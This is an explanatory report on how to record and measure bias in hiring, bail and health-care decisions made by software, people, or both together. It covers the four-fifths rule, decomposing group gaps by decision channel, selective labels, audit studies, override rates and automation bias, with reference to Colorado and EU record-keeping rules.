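According to the study's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers estimated this with a simulation, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold for extra help with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. No hospital could make these replacements in practice, because the simulation relies on illnesses recorded during the year the score is meant to predict.

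An experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. They trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
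| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a programme partly meant to save money. The researchers therefore called the maker's original choice to predict cost reasonable, though they showed that it reduced the share of Black patients selected.

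The researchers could also use the records to separate the software's contribution from the doctors'. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the hospital's actual rates, would have given 18.3%. The paper credits the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

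The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used the maker's data, and the paper describes putting the change into the product as a goal.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the study's published results named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment. A patient could therefore read how the bias worked but could not find out whether the software had scored her.

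According to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, researchers at the University of Chicago have since helped health systems list and examine their own algorithms, and when an algorithm goes wrong, the problem is often the wrong choice of target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method meant to catch a bad target earlier. Using a sample of 1,024 patients, the method picked the least biased of the same three targets. It can only compare targets that somebody has already measured, so a hospital that stored only costs could not use it this way.

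An investigator also needs the full list of the model's inputs, including accurate ones that look harmless. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same programme to show that when the target is a proxy, giving a model more information can make it worse at its intended task. For instance, living far from a clinic may lower a patient's costs without making her any healthier, so a model that knows the distance could predict her costs better and her needs worse.

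### What Colorado and the EU require

Neither Colorado's new law nor the EU's AI Act requires all the fields in the insurer's record.

The Colorado General Assembly divided the duties between the developer, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. The developer must tell the deployer the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known", and must give notice of significant updates. A person who gets an adverse outcome can ask the deployer for the system's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The deployer only has to share what the developer has supplied, so anything missing from the developer's documents can also be missing from the answer.

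The list does not expressly include the target. The maker of the hospital algorithm could have truthfully written that it was for identifying patients with complex needs and was trained on insurance claims. Unless the maker already regarded cost prediction as a known limitation, readers would not have learned that the score was a forecast of spending. The law also exempts most health-care providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, and the contractors who serve them, from these duties except in employment decisions. Hospitals need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with a fuller one for decisions about financial assistance.

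The law requires both developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. A developer's three years run from the creation of each record, and a deployer's from each decision. If a vendor documents version 3.2 in January 2027 and an employer uses it to reject someone in December 2029, the vendor may delete its documents in January 2030, while the employer must keep its own until December 2032. An employer would be wise to save a copy of everything the vendor sends.

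The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the target. It puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, anyone who trains such a system must consider, when managing its data, where they came from, why they were originally collected, and what they are "supposed to measure and represent". Developers must also examine the data for likely bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the police example. Under these rules, the maker of the hospital algorithm would have had to consider that its data came from insurance bills and that it was using spending to measure need. Article 10 doesn't itself give the deployer or the person affected a right to see this information.

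The Act's logging rules, due to apply to these uses from December 2027, are less specific. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, confirms that the Act doesn't specify what data to record, and suggests giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier.

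Providers (the Act's word for developers) and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 26*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act). An employer that uses a screening service on the vendor's computers may therefore hold no logs. Six months is also short for tracing bias. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, and if the logs had been kept only for the minimum period, most of those behind his rejections would be gone.

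### Where the trail stops

A lender that buys a credit score usually cannot record how the agency calculated it, and the agency may keep the method secret, as SCHUFA did. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial fix, in which the seller gives the buyer a fingerprint of the model and a signed reference to the relevant entry in the seller's own log. The lender would learn nothing more about the score, but a regulator with the power to inspect the agency could later find that entry and confirm that nobody had swapped the model. This works only if the seller keeps a log and agrees to provide the reference.

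Many developers of general language models do not disclose their training data, which leaves some of the largest gaps in the record. An HR software company that builds a CV screener on such a model can truthfully tell a Colorado employer that it does not know what is in the data. There are exceptions, such as OLMo, an open model whose developers describe in detail what text they used and how they filtered it. Even so, a list of the training text would rarely explain why the model gave one CV 54 points.

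A record can still capture what the employer or its vendor controls. The instruction given to a language model largely determines what it assesses, as the target does in an ordinary prediction model. "Rate this candidate's fit for our team" and "Rate this candidate's experience against the advert" may favour different people, so the record needs to include the exact wording, the model version, the settings and any documents the tool looked up. Many language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator who tests for bias by changing the name on a CV has to repeat the test often enough to tell a real difference from random variation.

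**Unrecorded chatbots.** A recruiter might paste ten CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, ask which three are strongest, and then type her decisions into the insurer's system. The record would show that a person read ten CVs and made ten human decisions. Colorado's definition may not cover the chatbot, because it excludes tools that answer questions in natural language if nobody markets or intends them for important decisions about people and a usage policy forbids that use. The exclusion depends on what the policy permits, even though the recruiter may have ignored the policy.

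This kind of gap is worse for an investigator than a blank field because nothing shows that information is missing. If the chatbot favours certain names, its bias will appear in the figures as the recruiter's. If the decision form had a required question such as "Did you use any other tool?", staff could hide the chatbot only by lying, though the question would not catch those who lie.

**Chains of agents.** An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, often using other software. Suppose one agent summarises each CV, a second scores the summaries, and a third decides whom to invite. If the first tends to leave out part-time work, its summaries will probably omit more of women's experience than men's. The second agent's log will look fair, because that agent gives identical summaries identical scores. To find the cause, an investigator has to link each score to the summary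 it was based on and each summary to the original CV.

Colorado excludes summarising tools only when they prepare material for human review, so the summariser would probably count as part of a covered system when its output goes to another program, but not when it goes to a recruiter.

Several recent papers argue for linked records of this kind, which computer scientists call provenance. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that responsibility for what agents do should be traceable and measurable across their whole life cycle, supporting this with formal analysis and preliminary experiments. *Operational Identity* (2026) cites PROV-AGENT, a more concrete effort that extends an existing web standard for provenance to cover agents' prompts, responses and decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of research software, considers PROV-AGENT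 too narrow because it mainly concerns agents built on large general-purpose models. It calls for records that connect any model's output to the input, the decision rule, the action taken and the consequence. For the insurer, that would mean one linked record covering the agents, the older CV-matching model and the threshold of 60.

In its guidance on auditability, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log an agent's actions and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. This could help an investigator find where to look, but the reasoning an agent writes down is another output and may not be what produced the decision. Rerunning the process with one input changed gives stronger evidence of the cause.

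The Consensus makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent across organisations. In hiring, this might be the employer or an HR platform, which would need logs from every vendor whose agent took part. *Agent-Native Applications* (November 2026) calls for a common format for such records, so that different systems could use them. Because the records can contain sensitive material, it also recommends redacting them, limiting how long organisations keep them, or storing only summaries. This can hinder a bias investigation, because the name, career break or foreign job title that an organisation redacts for privacy may be the detail that changed the score.

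## How labels make bias measurable

A single decision record can't show whether one group does worse than another, so an investigator sorts many records by group and counts the outcomes. Decision labels let the investigator also sort the records by whether a person or an AI decided, which can reverse the apparent difference between groups.

### The four-fifths rule

Investigators usually start by calculating an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the rates are 30% for men and 15% for women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, the best-known American benchmark, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Adverse impact means that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group enough that the employer has to justify it.

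The rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job discrimination law, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The HR association SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) describes the decision as a final rule. Employers can still be liable for unjustified unequal outcomes under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The ratio is also still used elsewhere, for example in New York City's audit law, which requires employers to publish it for some hiring software.

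The ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. An employer with 20 applicants from each group that interviews five from one and three from the other has a ratio of 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule, but moving a single interview would have made the groups equal. An employer with 5,000 applicants from each group that interviews 30% of one and 27% of the other has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, but the second group gets 150 fewer interviews, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times. The 1978 guidelines let agencies consider sample size and statistical significance, but many people who quote the rule don't.

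### Two employers with 10,000 applicants each

Suppose a bank and a retailer each receive 5,000 applications from group A and 5,000 from group B. At both, software decides some applications and staff decide the rest. The bank uses software for half of each group's applications. The retailer uses it for half of group A's applications and 90% of group B's.

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio |
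|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank:** software | 750 of 2,500 (30%) | 375 of 2,500 (15%) | 0.50 for B |
| **Bank:** staff | 750 of 2,500 (30%) | 1,125 of 2,500 (45%) | 0.67 for A |
| **Bank:** total | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| **Retailer:** software | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 900 of 4,500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| **Retailer:** staff | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 1.00 |
| **Retailer:** total | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,100 of 5,000 (22%) | 0.73 for B |

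The bank's software passes B at half the rate of A, while its staff favour B. If nobody labels which decisions were made by software and which by staff, an investigator sees only the totals, and the bank looks perfectly fair. If the software had passed B at the same rate as A, 375 more members of B would have passed. The staff passed 375 more members of B than they would have at A's rate, but those are different people, so this does not help the applicants the software turned away.

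Fixing only half the problem can also make the bank's totals misleading. If the bank corrects its software to pass 30% of both groups but does not correct its staff's decisions, B's overall rate rises to 37.5% and A's impact ratio falls to 0.8. A manager without labels might well blame the correction for this new gap in the totals.

Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies would normally not ask an employer to check the components of its selection process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates had failed a written promotion test more often than white candidates, but the state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed that the group did better overall. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, cite the ruling for the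 principle that one stage can discriminate unlawfully even when the whole process favours the group. A court might distinguish the bank's case, because its software and staff work side by side, whereas every candidate in Connecticut had to pass the same test. But the reasoning seems to carry over, because the rejected applicants are in the same position.

At the retailer, the totals fail the four-fifths rule even though neither the software nor the staff treat the groups differently, so separate audits of each would find no bias. B does worse because more of its applications go to the software, which passes fewer people. This could happen innocently, for example if the software handles online applications, staff handle those handed in at a shop, and B mostly applies online. Retraining the model or the recruiters would not help, so the retailer would have to change the routing, meaning the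 rule or habit that sends some applications to software and others to staff.

### Splitting a gap into its parts

Most real employers will have some of both problems. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate them in 1955, for comparing rates, such as death rates, between populations of different make-up. Applied here, the method treats software and staff as two channels and calculates two amounts for each:

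- **Routing part:** (A's share sent to the channel − B's share) × the average of the two groups' pass rates there.
- **Within-channel part:** (A's pass rate in the channel − B's pass rate) × the average of the two groups' shares sent there.

These add up, over both channels, to exactly the gap between the groups, because in each channel the cross terms cancel and leave A's share times A's pass rate minus B's share times B's pass rate.

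At the retailer, the routing part is (50% − 90%) × 20% = −8 points for software and (50% − 10%) × 40% = +16 points for staff, or +8 in total. The within-channel part is zero in both channels, so routing accounts for the whole gap between 30% and 22%. The −8 means only that fewer members of A passed via the software because fewer went there, so the two routing figures are meaningful only when added together.

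At the bank, the routing part is zero because half of each group's applications go to each channel. The within-channel part is (30% − 15%) × 50% = +7.5 points for software and (30% − 45%) × 50% = −7.5 points for staff. These cancel, so both parts total zero, and an investigator has to report the within-channel figure for each channel to show the gaps.

Now suppose that the retailer's software passes only 15% of B instead of 20%. B's overall rate falls to 17.5% and the gap widens to 12.5 points, of which the decomposition attributes 9 to routing and 3.5 to the software's treatment of B. Correcting the software alone would narrow the gap by 4.5 points rather than 3.5, because 90% of B's applications go through the software, while the formula uses the average of the two groups' shares, 70%. Equal routing alone would narrow the gap by 10 points rather than 9. The decomposition is useful for finding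 the main cause, but it only approximates how much a remedy would narrow the gap.

### When staff get the harder cases

The retailer's staff pass 40% of applications and its software passes 20%, but these rates aren't directly comparable if the two handle different kinds of application. The software may take the applications that plainly don't meet the requirements and leave the rest to staff, which would make the staff look more generous than they are. Or staff might get the difficult cases, such as foreign qualifications or long career breaks, and pass fewer than they otherwise would. The same problem can affect comparisons between groups when staff make all the decisions. If only group B's strongest applicants reach the staff, and staff pass them at the same rate as other groups, they may be holding B to a higher standard.

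Analysts often respond by adjusting for everything in the record, to compare people who look alike on paper. Jung and colleagues show that this can be badly misleading. They studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011, and looked at when officers frisked the person for weapons. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones. Adjusting for everything officers recorded before the frisk shrinks the gap from 13–14 percentage points to 3 or 4.

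But some of what officers recorded was a poor reason to frisk anyone. "Furtive movements", for instance, correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for such movements hides part of the disparity because it treats them as a good reason to frisk. Jung and colleagues instead used the stops from 2008 and 2009 to estimate, from all the recorded details, how likely each person was to be carrying a weapon. They then compared people in later stops who had the same estimated likelihood. Officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than white pedestrians with the same estimated risk. This gap is larger than the raw one because the white pedestrians they stopped were, on average, more likely to have a weapon.

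Economists and lawyers call the error included-variable bias. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in US law. The company promoted only people with a high-school diploma, a requirement that shut out most of its Black employees and had little to do with the work. Comparing only employees with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap, because the company excluded Black employees through that requirement.

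Analysts can make the same mistake with decision labels. At the retailer, software passes 20% of both groups and staff pass 40% of both, so an analyst who adjusts for who decided will find no disparity. The adjustment hides the cause, which is the rule that routes cases to software or staff. Analysts should investigate differences in who decided, and control for them only if the employer can show a good reason for the routing rule.

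The surest way to make human and AI cases comparable is to assign them at random. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Recruiters still made every hiring decision, so the experiment compares interviewers, not decision-makers. Applicants interviewed by AI got 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI, and applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. An employer that let everyone choose and then compared the offers would therefore have underestimated the AI's effect, because the AI would have interviewed more of the weaker applicants.

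Random assignment also leaves it to chance which applicants get a human decision-maker. Applicants may resent this, and Article 22 of the GDPR may forbid it. A simpler option is to have the software score the cases that staff decide, without showing staff the scores. The employer can then compare the scores with the staff's decisions on the same applications.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody knows how the applicants whom the bank's software rejected would have done in the job, so an investigator can't check whether the software was right to pass fewer members of B. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means known outcomes, not decision labels. The problem also hides bias, because if software wrongly rejects good applicants from B, the employer has no performance data on them, and a model trained on the employer's data won't learn from those mistakes.

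Bail decisions have the same problem, because a defendant can only miss a court date or get rearrested before trial if a judge releases her. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) works around it using 595,186 New York City cases. The courts assigned these cases roughly at random to 268 judges, so each judge saw similar defendants, but some released far more people than others.

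If a judge released everybody, we could count how many defendants go on to miss court or be arrested. No judge does that, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested, and extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss court or be arrested if released.

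They then trained an algorithm on data from the released defendants, leaving out race, and set it to recommend release for 73%, the city's actual release rate. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points. With a simpler model that resembled a widely used risk tool, it was 6.7 points.

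Ignoring the selective labels problem lowered the estimate here by only 1.2 points, which Arnold and colleagues take as a sign that the bias from selection is small in their setting. The same may well not hold in hiring. New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, while an insurer that interviews ten of 400 applicants learns something about only 2.5% of them.

An employer could still use the method if it assigned applications to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. It would have to record which recruiter handled each application, because the label "human" doesn't identify the recruiter.

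### Missing groups and small numbers

All these calculations need data on which group each person belongs to. Companies often lack it, as in the Workday case, and American regulators are about to have less of it. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' data on their workers' race and sex, which it had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The data covered workers, not applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from it, but it could help regulators decide which employers to look at.

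Analysts can estimate group membership from other data, such as guessing race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Wrong guesses make gaps look smaller and could hide a small one. Suppose an investigator at the bank guesses correctly for 80% of each group, and her mistakes are unrelated to who passed. The software's pass rates of 30% and 15% will look like 27% and 18%, and the impact ratio will look like 0.67 instead of 0.5.

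Labels also split the data into smaller samples. Suppose an employer has 400 applicants, 200 from each group, and software and staff each decide 100 from each group. If every applicant has the same 30% chance of passing, the software's impact ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 30% of the time, and so will the staff's. At least one of the two will therefore appear to fail the four-fifths rule about half the time, even though the process is fair.

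Combining several months or several similar jobs can help, but the combined figures describe two different systems if a vendor has updated its model or a manager has changed the threshold in the meantime. An investigator can detect such a change only if each record includes the software's version and the threshold at the time.

### Matched applications and repeated runs

Investigators can avoid many of these problems by inventing the applicants. They send two applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then compare the replies. They know each applicant's group because they chose it, and any difference in the replies beyond chance must come from the detail they changed.

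Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, gave several language models about 361,000 CVs with randomly varied details. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than equally qualified white men. These differences would shift the chance of being hired by an estimated 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. That is about the size of the gap at the large companies, but the studies used different jobs and CVs and measured different outcomes, so the two results don't show whether people or models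 are more biased.

Outside testers can miss bias because they see only the replies. If they sent matched pairs of applications to the bank, software would decide about half the pairs and staff the other half, and the two biases would cancel as they do for real applicants. The testers would report that the bank treats A and B alike. If each reply were truthfully labelled as decided by software or by staff, they could sort the pairs by label and find both biases.

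An investigator inside the company can run such tests directly on the software, but she can hardly run them on recruiters, who may notice the same CV under a second name. If the program always gives the same score to the same input, she needs to test each version of a CV only once and should focus on varying the CVs.

Testing a language model takes many more runs if its answers vary from run to run. If it recommends a CV 54% of the time under one name and 50% under another, it takes roughly 2,500 runs for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the result applies to only one CV, and the effect of a name may be different on a stronger or weaker one.

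### People and software on the same cases

When people and software judge the same applicants, differences in the applicants can't explain differences in the results. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared how a Fortune 500 company's CV screeners and two kinds of algorithm judged the same applications for professional jobs. The first algorithm was a standard model trained on past decisions to pick the applicants most likely to be hired. Its picks were hired at a higher rate than the screeners' picks, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The second gave extra credit to applicants the company knew little about, because the company might learn something by interviewing them. Its picks were also hired at a higher rate than the screeners' picks, and they were a more diverse group.

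Both algorithms would carry the same decision label, but one would be more biased than people at this company and the other would not. An investigator therefore has to be able to trace the label to the objective that the developer set.

The New York bail data allow a similar comparison. In a companion study of the judges' decisions, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky defendants. For their algorithm, which did not use race as an input, the share was 76%. These are shares of two different gaps, so they don't show whether the judges or the algorithm were more biased. But they suggest that replacing the judges with a race-blind model would have left much of the unequal treatment in place.

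### Whether software is easier to investigate than people

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can make discrimination easier to prove. When a manager rejects someone, most of the evidence about why is in the manager's head, and she may lie about her reasons or not know them. With a learned model, an investigator can separately examine people's choices about what the model predicts, what information it may use and which past cases it learned from. The investigator can also run the finished model on altered cases to see what would have changed the result.

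The British medical school's program copied the selectors' bias and so made it measurable. The Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score. Nobody could have got such a figure by studying the selectors. The hospital algorithm is an even better example, because Obermeyer and colleagues could trace its bias to the choice of what it predicted.

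Kleinberg and his co-authors attach the condition that the law must make organisations keep the training data, the objective and the model, and let investigators see them. In practice, this condition is the weakest part of their argument, especially for language models with undisclosed training data. An investigator can still test how such a model responds to altered CVs, but she can't find out where the response came from, so she loses half of the advantage they describe. Jung and colleagues add that a language model's hiring recommendations aren't guaranteed to correspond to a valid estimate of how productive someone will be.

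In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are also hard to see into. They suspect that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this argument to the premises that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people and that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

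Some psychological research supports the idea that people overestimate each other's transparency. Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this bothers people less than unexplained AI decisions do, because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (Young, 2022, summarising their research for the British Psychological Society).

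Critics mostly attack the second premise. Hill argues that the concern was always that AI is opaque in a very different way from people, not that it is more opaque. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. There is also a practical case for this in hiring, where one model may score applicants for hundreds of employers, so a fault in it reaches far more people than one recruiter's prejudice.

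An investigator can trace bias without knowing anyone's reasons, so the dispute matters less here than it first appears. She needs to know who decided what about whom, and ideally to be able to test the decider. Software is clearly easier to test than people, but an organisation can choose to keep records of decisions made by either.

### Labelling the human decisions too

If Zerilli and colleagues are right that human decisions are as opaque as a model's, organisations should record more about human decisions, not just relax the requirements for software. Most disclosure laws, however, require a label only for software's part in a decision.

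An auditor working under such a law would examine the bank's software, find an impact ratio of 0.5 and perhaps have it switched off. All 10,000 applications would then go to staff, who pass 30% of A and 45% of B. The bank would have replaced a hidden bias against B with a visible one against A. Nobody would have expected this, because nobody had been asked to measure the staff's pass rates.

The human records also provide a baseline for the software. A pass rate of 15% for B could reflect the model, the applicants or the job, and the staff's decisions on similar applications help to tell these apart. The records are especially useful if the model learned from the same staff's decisions.

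New York's police show that an organisation can record human judgements in a standard way at scale. After every stop, officers had to fill in a form with the time, the place, the person's race and the reasons for the stop. The reasons may have been afterthoughts. But because officers recorded them the same way 2.2 million times, outsiders could work out years later that some, like "furtive movements", predicted very little, without knowing what any officer was thinking.

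For a recruiter's decisions, a comparable form would need the fields in the insurer's record, plus which recruiter decided and what instructions she had.

But such records also measure individual staff. A recruiter who decides on 100 applicants from each group has the same 30% chance of failing the four-fifths rule by luck, so an employer that ranked its recruiters by impact ratio would unfairly accuse many of them of bias. People who can be identified in the figures may also resist being counted, as the French ban on analysing judges suggests. An employer can avoid much of this by publishing results for staff as a group and examining individual recruiters only when it has enough of their decisions to rule out luck.

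## When a person signs off on the system's output

At many employers, software scores an application and a recruiter then makes the decision. Only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024, according to a survey by the website Resume Builder that Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite in *No Thoughts Just AI*.

These AI-shaped decisions are the hardest to trace, because a person and a program together produce a single result. If older applicants do worse, the software may have scored them too low and the recruiter may have gone along with it. Or the scores may be fair and the recruiter may mark older people down. She might also accept a low score without question when the applicant is 58, but check the CV when the applicant is 28. In that last case, an audit of the software would show no bias, and a test of the recruiter working without it might show none either, because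 she is biased only in deciding which scores to believe.

### What the reviewer thought first

To tell these cases apart, the employer needs to store the software's recommendation, the recruiter's own view if she formed one before seeing it, and her final decision. The insurer's record of the applicant who scored 54 has the recommendation and the decision, but nothing to show whether the recruiter would have rejected her anyway. The extra entry makes that visible:

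| Recruiter's first view | Software's recommendation | Final decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Reject | Reject | The recommendation changed her mind |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | She would have rejected the applicant anyway |
| Interview | Reject | Interview | She overrode the software |

Without the first column, the top two rows look identical.

It takes time for a recruiter to read a CV and write down a first view before she sees the score, so an employer with thousands of applications could require this for a random sample only. Or it could hide the score in a random sample of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. The comparison would show how much the scores change the results for each group, though it wouldn't explain any one decision.

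### Counting overrides in both directions

The override rate is how often the human's final decision differs from the system's recommendation. A single overall rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. The software recommends 300 from each group for interview, and recruiters make the final decisions.

| | Group A | Group B |
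|---|---|---|
| Software recommended an interview | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Recruiters turned down someone it recommended | 30 of 300 (10%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| Recruiters interviewed someone it did not recommend | 70 of 700 (10%) | 25 of 700 (3.6%) |
| All overrides | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Interviewed | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

The final impact ratio is 0.74, but neither the software's ratio of 1.00, which would pass an audit, nor the override rate of 10% for both groups shows a problem. Recruiters mostly used their overrides to interview group A applicants the software had not recommended and to turn down group B applicants it had. As a result, group A got 90 more interviews than group B. Half of that gap came from recruiters turning down more of B's recommended applicants, and half from their interviewing fewer of B's other applicants.

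Uneven overrides aren't proof of bias. If the software had underrated B, recruiters would have been right to override it more often in B's favour. They may also have known something that wasn't in the software's data, such as that a professional licence had expired. An investigator could read the recorded reasons for the overrides, then give a sample of those applications to another recruiter without the names, scores or first recruiter's decision.

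A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. Recruiters who change 1% of recommendations may have excellent software, or they may be approving its recommendations without reading the applications. An employer can find out by including some applications with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the recruiters catch.

### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Automation bias has several causes. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a finding that reviewers often lack "the time, context or skills" to judge the individual case. Other causes are psychological. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from survey research, where people who check someone else's answer tend to save effort by accepting it. It also cites evidence that people rely on an algorithm more once it has performed well. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people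 stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Indiana University, tested what happens when the recommendation is racially biased. They paid 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview from five CVs. The four qualified candidates were two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, whose work histories other people had rated as about equally good. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him, so each remaining answer contained two candidates of one race and one of the other.

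The researchers invented the recommendations. In the moderate version, the recommendations favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in an earlier test. In the severe version, they favoured one race every time. The table gives the results for the eight high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who picked both white candidates |
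|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who chose evenly on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. With a 75% chance that both white candidates were picked, each white candidate had an 87.5% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 62.5% chance. The impact ratio was 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule.

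The study is weaker evidence on whether people would follow a plainly bad recommendation. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie, and the software never recommended the unqualified man. The participants also weren't filling a real job or answering to a boss. But an employer with 400 applications will have many near-ties, and a small push in the same direction on each is enough to produce a gap. Hiring experience made no clear difference to the participants' choices.

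Participants' opinions of the recommendations were a poor guide to how far they followed them. When the severe recommendations favoured non-white candidates, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor quality were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than they were without any recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason not to base a decision label on the recruiter's later account of whether the score influenced her.

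Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before they looked at the CVs. They chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on such tests to reduce bias.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so their results are about how people respond to recommendations, and newer models don't make them out of date. A 2026 model may have less bias to pass on, but it may also be right more often, which gives a recruiter less reason to check it.

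### Judges who see a risk score

Judges are a better test of whether a reviewer can resist a recommendation, because they have legal training, must answer for their decisions, and often know things the software doesn't. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. Researchers there ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail decisions. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to estimate whether they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the score into a recommendation.

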